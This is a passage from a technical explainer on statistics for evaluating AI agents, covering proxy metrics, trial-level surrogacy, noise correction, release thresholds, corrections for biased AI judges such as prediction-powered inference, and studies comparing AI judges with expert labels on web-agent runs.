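The true effects have a trial-level R² of 0.6. To decide whether to release a new prompt that scored three points higher, the team needs the probability that the prompt fails to improve the outcome, given its measured effect on the score. The R² alone does not give this probability. The team can estimate it from past interventions only if the new prompt comes from the same population.

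### Why the two levels are independent

Schultzberg proves that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent by giving one example in each direction. Suppose that within every A/B test, a surrogate recorded for each user satisfies Prentice's main criterion, so the version a user received affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose also that four kinds of intervention are equally common.

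| Intervention | Effect on the surrogate | Outcome gained per point of surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| D | +2 | −½ | −1 |

An intervention's effect on a surrogate metric has no predictive value if raising the surrogate is as likely to do harm as good, whether it rises by one point or two. This can happen when a one-point increase corresponds to a different change in the real outcome in each experiment. The length of a customer's chat might behave like this if long chats meant careful help in one experiment and confusion in another.

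For the opposite case, suppose an intervention raises every user's surrogate and outcome by 2, while chance shifts the two measures independently. Other interventions have effects of different sizes, but each has the same effect on both measures, so the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. Yet among users of the same version, the surrogate is unrelated to the outcome. Prentice's criterion also fails, because users with the same surrogate value have different expected outcomes depending on their version. At a surrogate value of 1, the expected outcome is 2 for a user who had the new version and bad luck on the surrogate, and 0 for a user who had the old version and good luck.

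Breast cancer trials provide a real example of strong individual-level but weak trial-level surrogacy. Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and a "pathological complete response" means that no tumour remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse, of patients without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.25, so a drug's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on later events.

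Buyse and colleagues give another possible reason besides direct effects and common causes, which can also produce the surrogate paradox. Doctors may treat patients without a complete response more aggressively after surgery, which can cancel the advantage of the drug with the better response rate. A support team that handed low-scoring conversations to human staff would weaken the link between score and resolution in the same way. Buyse and colleagues reject some researchers' argument that the association among individual patients justifies accepting complete response as a surrogate, although they grant that 12 trials are few and that the treatments differed widely.

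### How noise hides a relationship

A team never observes α_i and β_i. It has only estimates, which are noisy because the evaluation uses a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users. If the two errors are unrelated, they leave the covariance of the measured effects unchanged on average, but they increase both variances. The reliability of a measured effect is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between interventions:

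reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

With many past interventions, the R² of the measured effects approaches

observed R² = reliability of score effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

For the support agent, the reliabilities are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.3²) = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will therefore measure 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and might abandon a useful evaluation if it mistook this for the true value.

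*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for experiments like those at Netflix, adding more past interventions doesn't remove the bias. Larger experiments reduce it. In simulations of 30 clinical trials with a true trial-level R² of 0.90, *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* reports a median estimate of 0.78 with 60 patients per trial and 0.87 with 300. When the individual-level relationship was much weaker, the estimates were only slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.86.

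Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is if the errors in the proxy and the outcome are correlated. This happens easily when both are measured on the same users, since a group that happens to contain more enthusiastic customers will do better on both. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with synthetic data. The true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or about 0.53. The example is exaggerated, but in 307 real A/B tests of a recommendation system, the paper found many proxies whose noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

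### Subtracting the noise

When the errors are unrelated and the team knows their size, it can compute the variances and covariance of the measured effects across past interventions, then subtract the average squared standard error from each variance and leave the covariance unchanged. For the support agent, the measured variances are about 5 and 0.18, and the covariance is 0.465. Subtraction gives 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, so the corrected R² is 0.465²/(4 × 0.09) = 0.60. Schultzberg takes this correction from methods for combining clinical trials, where it goes back to DerSimonian and Laird (1986).

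Schultzberg tested it on 1,000 simulated records of 200 interventions each. The results for a true R² of 0.5 were as follows.

| Noise variance relative to true variance | Average R², uncorrected | Average R², corrected | Typical error of the corrected R² (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Double | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The correction removes most of the bias, but a team has only one record, and the estimate from it may be far off. With double noise and a true R² of 0.2, the typical error is 0.24, which is larger than the true R² itself. Schultzberg also computed 95% bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the past interventions. With equal noise and a true R² of 0.5, these intervals contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time for records of 100 to 400 interventions, so they were slightly too narrow.

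Subtracting the noise variance can give badly wrong results if the record leaves out interventions that failed an earlier check. Suppose the true effects on score and outcome both have a variance of 1, the noise in each has a variance of 0.5, and the true R² is 0.6. If the team ran A/B tests only on interventions with an above-average measured score, the score effects in the record have a variance of about 0.55 instead of 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves about 0.05, and the formula gives an impossible R² above 2. The usual fix is to cap R² at 1, which makes a fairly good evaluation look perfect. Schultzberg gives a correction for such records, but it requires knowing the rule used to select the interventions.

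Bibaut and colleagues' jackknife estimator doesn't need reported standard errors and can handle correlated errors. It multiplies each user's result by the average effect among the other users in the same experiment. The noise in one user's result is unrelated to the noise in another's, so on average only the true effects remain in the product.

### When the judge is less accurate on one version

Adding tasks reduces random noise but not an AI judge's systematic errors. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only shrinks the difference between them, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this factor is 0.85, so a real gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. The shrinkage doesn't weaken trial-level surrogacy if the factor is the same for every intervention, because all the score effects shrink in proportion and R² stays at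 0.6. A factor that drifts over time, perhaps because the team updates the judge, weakens the measured relationship. The loss is small if the drift is unrelated to the interventions' effects. In the running example, such drift with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.85 lowers R² from 0.60 to about 0.57.

Unequal accuracy is more dangerous. Let p₀ and p₁ be the true success rates of the old and new versions. Writing Se₀ and Sp₀ for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old version, and Se₁ and Sp₁ for those on the new one, Schultzberg derives

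measured difference = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)(p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − p₁)

The last two terms don't depend on whether the new version is better. Suppose its true success rate is 65%, a gain of 2.0 points, but the judge's sensitivity to its successes is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

| | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
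| Successes that the judge passes | 56.70% | 56.55% | −0.15 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 1.85% | 1.75% | −0.10 |
| Reported pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

With this judge, any real gain smaller than about 2.3 points looks like a loss. If the judge's specificity were instead three points lower on the new version, because that version's failures sounded more convincing, the measured difference would rise by about one point. A new version that solved no more problems would then appear to be an improvement. On harder tasks, where only 20% of runs succeed, the same gap in specificity would add 2.4 points.

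Schultzberg also considers a case with the same gap in sensitivity, where the old version succeeds 60% of the time and the new version's true success rate is 1.6 points higher. With 1,000 tasks per version, the measured difference has the wrong sign 58% of the time. Adding tasks moves this share towards 100%, because it reduces the random error around an average difference that has the wrong sign.

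Two known causes of such gaps are that AI judges tend to favour their own outputs and that some prefer one company's style, as Han and Kim found with GPT-6 Luna. Replacing the agent's model could easily trigger either bias, while a small edit to a prompt might trigger neither. The bias would then vary with the type of intervention and distort the covariance, which the subtraction method does not adjust.

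To find out whether a judge has the same error rates on two versions, people have to label outputs from both. With sensitivities near 0.9, a team needs roughly 900 truly successful replies from each version to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference in sensitivity down to three points. If the team knows only that neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than three points, the measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

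### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.6 is hard to turn into a decision. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. According to *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, this threshold is also more robust to measurement error than the trial-level R².

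Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, used 20 trials to calculate how much a new treatment must improve a surrogate outcome to predict longer survival. In early disease, the treatment must cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7%. In advanced disease, it must cut the rate of progression or death by at least 14%, but this threshold rises to 23% without one trial of 150 patients that showed unusually large benefits. These thresholds assume that researchers know the treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly. In practice, they have only an estimate, so its whole confidence interval must clear the threshold.

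Schultzberg's version includes the uncertainty of the new measurement from the start. Assume that α and β follow a joint normal distribution across interventions, with covariance C, and let A be the variance of measured score effects, noise included. For a new intervention with a measured score effect x, the outcome effect β then has a normal distribution with

mean = average β + (C/A) × (x − average α)
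variance = variance of β − C²/A

For the support agent, C is 0.465 and A is 4 + 1 = 5. The predicted effect on the outcome is 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5), and the standard deviation around it is √0.0468, or about 0.216. The risk that an intervention does not help is the probability, under this distribution, that its effect is zero or less.

| Measured effect on the score | Predicted effect on the outcome | Probability of no improvement |
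|---|---|---|
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% |

An intervention that raises the score by two points still has a 19% chance of not helping customers, even though that gain is two standard errors from zero and most teams would call it statistically significant. The risk remains because the score predicts the outcome imperfectly, even when the measured gain is real.

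To keep the risk at 10% or less, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Solving for x gives the threshold:

x* = average α + (1.28 × standard deviation − average β) × A/C

This comes to 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) × 10.76, or 2.94 points. Replacing 1.28 with −1.28 gives the lower threshold, −3.02. The team releases an intervention that scores above 2.94, rejects one that scores below −3.02, and A/B tests anything in between. Medical statisticians had already derived a threshold of this form. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, credit it to Elliott and colleagues, who asked how large a benefit on a surrogate must be before harm to the outcome becomes unlikely.

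In the running example, the rule releases 13.7% of interventions and rejects 5.8%, so about 80% still need an A/B test. Only 4.9% of the released interventions fail to help, which is below the 10% limit because most of them score well above the threshold. Released interventions improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all interventions. The next table shows how these results depend on the trial-level R².

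| Trial-level R² | Release above | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test | Released without improving the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Even a proxy with an R² of 0.9, better than most of the medical surrogates that Molenberghs and colleagues examined, would replace fewer than half of the A/B tests, because many interventions have effects close to zero and no imperfect proxy can determine the sign of a tiny effect. The evaluation's precision also matters, but only up to a point. Halving its standard error lowers the release threshold from 2.94 to 2.36, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18. But if R² stayed at 0.6, about 69% of the interventions would still need A/B tests even if the evaluation had no noise.

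The threshold also depends on how often interventions work. In the example, about 57% truly improve the outcome. If the average effect were −0.05 instead of +0.05, this share would be 43% and the release threshold would rise to about 4.0. Success may be rarer in practice. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of A/B tests end in a shipped improvement, a figure that excludes improvements too small to detect. Spotify, where Schultzberg works, recommends using evaluations to choose which ideas to test and still running the A/B tests.

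### Choosing and combining proxies

Because the new measurement is noisy, the best proxy for a decision isn't always the one with the highest true R². Tripuraneni and colleagues judge a proxy by the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Squaring this gives the reliability of the proxy's effects times the true R². For the support agent's evaluation, that is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An evaluation with a true R² of 0.5 but a reliability of 0.98 gets 0.49, which makes it slightly better for the decision. With enough additional tasks, the support agent's evaluation would become the better one.

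Tripuraneni and colleagues used this measure to combine three proxies into one, with weights that depend on the size of the experiment. On held-out experiments, the combined proxy had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. If effects are normally distributed with mean zero, a proxy effect with a correlation of 0.30 has the same sign as the true effect only about 60% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a change in the support agent's evaluation score, with a correlation of √0.48 (about 0.69), would have the same sign as the true effect about 74% of the time.

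A team that runs an A/B test can still use the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) considers companies that can observe the true outcome, such as whether subscribers stay, but whose interventions usually have effects too small to detect. It combines the measured effects on the proxy and the outcome in a weighted average, using past experiments to determine the weights. The proxy gets more weight if it is closely aligned with the outcome and less if the experiment is large, with no weight in an infinitely large experiment. A company with a good proxy should therefore run more experiments and make each one smaller.

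### How the rule performs with imperfect knowledge

The figures for the release rule are calculated as if the team knew the averages, variances and covariance exactly, but a real team has to estimate them from past interventions. Schultzberg simulated this estimation with a 5% risk limit.

| Past interventions | Average share of releases that don't help | Teams whose share exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
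| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

On average the rule stays well within its limit, but with 100 past interventions, one team in five would exceed it without knowing. In the worst simulated case, 16.8% of releases didn't help. A cautious team can set a stricter limit than it needs. It should also avoid revising a prompt until the score just clears the threshold, because the average risk is below the limit only when many releases clear the threshold by a wide margin.

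The rule also assumes that true effects are normally distributed, which makes the relationship between score and outcome a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. Chou calls this assumption a "workhorse model" in the research on A/B tests. It makes the algebra easy, but Schultzberg offers no substantive argument that it holds. The assumption would fail if users didn't notice small improvements in quality, or if quality were already so high that further gains in the score no longer mattered.

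Schultzberg therefore simulated records of 200 interventions that broke one assumption at a time, with a risk limit of 10%.

| Departure from the model | True R² | Average estimated R² | Released | Released without improving the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.61 | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| More extreme effects than a normal distribution has | 0.60 | 0.61 | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Skewed effects on the score | 0.60 | 0.62 | 13.0% | 4.2% |
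| Reported standard errors 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Errors in score and outcome correlated at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 26.0% | 9.6% |
| Errors in score and outcome correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| Hidden mixture of two kinds of intervention | 0.33 | 0.34 | 3.9% | 26.2% |

The rule works nearly as well when effects are extreme or skewed. Understated standard errors make it too strict, so the team runs more A/B tests than it needs to, but this does not harm users. Correlated errors make the rule too lenient, so a team should compute the evaluation score and the outcome from different user sessions.

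The hidden mixture is by far the worst case. For one intervention in five, the score has a weaker and shifted relationship to the outcome, and the team can't tell which interventions these are. The estimate of R² is nearly correct and the rule releases very few interventions, yet more than a quarter of those released fail to help. This can happen because R² describes the average relationship over all interventions, while a release decision depends on the few with very large gains in the score. The unreliable kind may be overrepresented among those few. Checks on groups that the team can identify, such as prompt edits and model swaps, may miss the problem. Outcome data on released interventions would reveal it, but a team that releases them without an A/B test stops collecting those data.

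## Correcting a cheap score with a small sample of true outcomes

A team can keep collecting true outcomes without having experts judge every run. It scores all runs with the proxy, then has experts determine which runs in a random sample truly succeeded. These labelled runs show how the proxy errs, so the team can correct the score for all the others. This gives an estimate of one system's true success rate on one set of tasks, but it doesn't show whether the next improvement in the proxy score will come with an improvement in true success.

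### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The simplest correction takes the formula for the observed pass rate and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the judge passed 48% with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The formula gives 0.28/0.70, or 40%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

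In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its labelled runs, and errors in these estimates widen the interval. Write p for the pass rate on n unlabelled runs, θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled successes and failures. Then

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

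Suppose the team has 10,000 unlabelled runs and 200 labelled ones, of which 80 succeeded and 120 failed. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, its 95% margin of error would be ±1.4 percentage points. With error rates estimated from the 200 labels, the margin is ±7.3 points. Uncertainty in those error rates accounts for 96% of the variance, so scoring more runs with the judge would hardly narrow the margin.

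That margin is wider than the ±6.8 points the team would get by ignoring the judge and reporting the success rate of the 200 labelled runs. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. At 0.90, the correction helps only for true success rates between 17% and 83%. They estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

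### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels more directly. They average the proxy over the unlabelled runs, then add the proxy's average error on the labelled runs:

estimate = average proxy score (unlabelled runs) + average of (true outcome − proxy score) (labelled runs)

Suppose the judge passes 48% of the 10,000 unlabelled runs. Of the 200 labelled runs, it passes 100 (50%), but only 86 (43%) truly succeed, so it overstates success by seven points. The corrected estimate is 48 − 7 = 41%. This is lower than the 43% from the labels alone because the judge passed slightly more of the labelled runs than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests the labelled sample was slightly easier.

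The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being evaluated and nobody used their labels to build the judge. A team that tuned the judge's prompt on the same 200 runs would underestimate the judge's errors on the others. Survey statisticians have long known this method as the difference estimator.

The variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of labelled runs, plus the variance of its verdicts divided by the number of unlabelled runs. In the example, this is 0.1536/200 + 0.2496/10,000, which gives a margin of ±5.5 points. Matching that margin with labels alone would take about 300 labelled runs.

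A weight λ allows the team to trust the judge more or less:

estimate = success rate (labelled) + λ × [pass rate (unlabelled) − pass rate (labelled)]

This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased proxy, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Setting it to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, as Fiedler shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The estimate is most precise when λ is the covariance of verdict and outcome divided by the variance of the verdicts, reduced slightly if there are few unlabelled runs. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give these results for the example.

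| Method | Weight λ | 95% margin (points) | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ±6.8 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | ±7.3 | 172 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±5.5 | 303 |
| Optimal weight | 0.66 | ±5.0 | 372 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it multiplies any chance difference between the two pass rates by 1.43. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use labels from the system under evaluation.

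With the optimal weight, each label is worth about 1.9 labels without a judge. Most of that gain comes from the first thousand unlabelled runs, which raise a label's value to 1.65, while an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.89. This matters for agents because each extra proxy score requires another agent run, which may cost far more than the judge's verdict on it.

### The limit on label savings

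A better method cannot raise that ceiling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator can beat the optimally weighted one when proxy and outcome are both pass/fail and the labelled runs are a random sample. The most it can multiply the value of a label by is

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true outcome. In the example ρ² is 0.47.

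Their main theorem applies to a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it assesses succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many runs it scores.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 900 of 1,000 runs and a judge gets 100 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong. At best, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly rejects 100 good runs. Only half of the runs it rejects are then real failures, ρ² is 0.44, and the maximum gain is 1.8. If its 100 mistakes were instead to pass all 100 failures, it would pass every run, and its verdicts would be worthless even though 90% of them were correct.

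Comparing the judge's accuracy with the agent's success rate makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can save more labelling when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could make each label as informative as up to four labels used without the judge. Labelling different kinds of task at different rates might also help a little, though in their tests it rarely changed the overall result for the newest models.

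The theorem as stated covers only systems that succeed at least half the time, but ρ doesn't depend on which outcome counts as 1. The same limit therefore applies to an agent that usually fails, if the judge is right no more often than the agent fails. On the harder tasks from the earlier example, where only 10% of runs succeed, the same judge is right 81% of the time and the maximum gain is just 1.3. The theorem doesn't apply to the original example, because the judge is right on 84% of runs and the agent fails on only 60%. In that example, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 could make each label worth about five labels used without the judge.

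Dorner and colleagues computed the maximum gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. It stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Replacing pass/fail verdicts with the judge's probabilities always increased the gain, but it still stayed below two for models roughly as strong as the judge. For such graded scores, they prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method. Lee and colleagues' result for Chatbot Arena is consistent with this limit, although their test is harder to pass because it uses the less precise Rogan–Gladen correction.

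A team that skips the true labels can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 70% of a set of yes/no questions right, and the team uses its answers as the key. One model gets the same 70% right plus another 10% of the set, and a second gets the same 70% right plus another 20%. Their true scores are 80% and 90%, but against the judge's key they score 90% and 80%. The better model scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong, and the key marks those answers as errors.

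### Reusing labels from other tasks or systems

Whether one set of labelled runs can be used to correct every later evaluation depends on what has changed since the labelling. Reusing the labels is appealing because the savings described above are modest.

If only the success rate differs between the labeled runs and the new ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works but prediction-powered inference does not. Suppose the team's labels come from the harder tasks, where 10% of runs succeed and the judge passes 27%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that 17-point gap from the judge's 48% pass rate on the new runs and gives 31%, but the true success rate is 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 40% because it takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labels, and those have not changed.

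If the judge's accuracy differs between systems, reusing labels across them can be worse than no correction. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

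| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned weight, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error in an estimate that already had the wrong sign, and its interval did not reflect this error. Using separate labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen formula then divided by a number near zero, which made the interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference gave the right sign but still overstated the lead.

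Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each system, and the difference between systems, before sharing any labels. This check requires labels from every system, so sharing saves fewer labels. It can also miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's accuracy did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction nevertheless put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels estimated the difference at −0.9 points.

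### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose reusing labels and testing each time whether the reuse is justified. Their method adapts the surrogate index from economics, replacing the short-term measures with the judge's score. It uses a small labelled sample to fit a curve from the judge's score to the expected true score. The curve can account for answer length, because AI judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. The method then applies the curve to every answer a system gives and averages the results.

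The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems:

- Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, the base system that supplied the labels for the curve
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a rewritten prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- an adversarial system with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the "true" scores.

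With true scores for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, averaged over 50 random repetitions. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. The 99% is the most favourable figure; the average across all sample sizes and shares of labels was 94%, and the raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Most of the improvement came from including answer length, since the curve alone reached only 92%. Some of the ten pairs were also poor tests of the method. Four were easy because they included the deliberately bad system, and one had an arbitrary order because it compared the base system with its own copy.

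Calibration made a much larger difference to the scores themselves. On a 100-point scale, the typical error fell from 8.3 points with raw judge scores to 2.3 with calibrated ones. The 95% intervals computed from raw scores contained the true value in none of the 50 repetitions. Collecting more scores narrows these intervals but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Landesberg and Narayan add the average remaining error on the labelled answers to the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference, and refit the curve on each of 2,000 random resamples of the data. Their intervals then contained the true value about 95% of the time.

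The audit takes a small labelled sample from each new system and tests whether the curve's average error on that system is zero. The copy, the rewritten prompt and the larger model passed. The adversarial system failed because the curve overestimated its scores by 31 points out of 100. When a system fails, the method reports no score for it until someone fits a new curve. This error did not change the ranking, because the adversarial system came last even with its inflated score.

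Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. The audit tests only the average, so overrated answers to one kind of prompt can cancel underrated answers to another, and a small sample will miss small errors. The audit also requires extra labels, which the $4.05 doesn't include. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system, so four new systems would need 200 to 800, while the curve needed only about 250.

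They also derive how to divide a budget between labels and judge scores. The best ratio of labels to scores is

√(cost of a judge score / cost of a label) × √(label variance / score variance)

where the variances are the contributions of one label and one score to the uncertainty of the result. For 1,000 prompts in their experiment, this comes to about 17%, more than three times the 5% behind the headline result. The cheaper setting ranked systems well but gave up precision.

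The 99% figure measures agreement with another AI judge. GPT-5 received the same instructions as GPT-4.1 nano, so if both models overrate the same polished but unhelpful answers, neither the curve nor the audit can detect the error. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the chosen standard matches what people value, and their method does not cover how to choose it. The tasks are also single replies to chat prompts, with no tools and no sequence of actions that could fail partway through.

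A smaller experiment is closer to agents' work. Five systems wrote short Python programs for 257 problems, GPT-4o mini estimated the chance that each program was correct, and unit tests determined whether it was. Two systems failed the audit. One had been instructed to write buggy code, and the other was GPT-4o mini itself, which overrated its own programs by 6.5 points. For the other two new systems, labels for 5% of the programs cut the error of the raw scores by 18%, and labels for 10% cut it by 32%. True success here means passing the tests, which METR's study treated as the proxy.

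### Reporting a corrected score

Readers can't judge a corrected score unless they know how many labels it rests on and where those came from. Evaluators who follow Fiedler's checklist also state whether the score is raw or corrected and by which method, whether systems shared labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If the judge turns out to be poor or uneven, the remedy is to weaken the claim, not to try other methods until one gives a pleasing number.

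*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the decisions of an AI judge, which assessed whether two points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Against human labels, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study computed each interval from 10,000 resamples, drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. It resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper resemble each other. Agent evaluations with several runs per task should resample whole tasks for the same reason.

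The study also states that its figures assume the judge is equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by including the judge's error rates in the estimate and allowing them to differ between groups of outputs. For an agent, these groups might be short and long runs.

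## Studies that compare AI judges with the true result of agent runs

How useful a correction is depends on how good the judge is, and most of the judges described so far scored chat replies or short programs. Agent runs are harder to judge because they can last dozens of steps, the step that matters may come in the middle, and the agent usually ends with its own account of what it did, which may be wrong.

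### Web tasks

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to office work on an IT management platform. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of the runs and decided whether each had achieved its goal. They could also open the website when the screenshots left doubt. A second researcher independently labelled a subset and agreed with the first on 89.3% of those runs.

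A comparison of 12 AI judges with the benchmarks' own automated checks used the experts' labels as true success. The table gives the results for the checks and four of the judges. Its last column is sensitivity divided by precision, which equals the number of runs the judge or check passed for each run that truly succeeded.

| Evaluator | Precision | Sensitivity | Runs passed per 100 true successes |
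|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that any of them passed had failed. The automated checks instead marked nearly half of the successful runs as failures. In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the check accepts only the name by itself.

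Errors of this size affected some agents more than others on WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own copies of shopping, forum and other sites. This makes them more serious than if they had affected all agents equally.

| Agent | Success rate by experts | By GPT-4o judge | By automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
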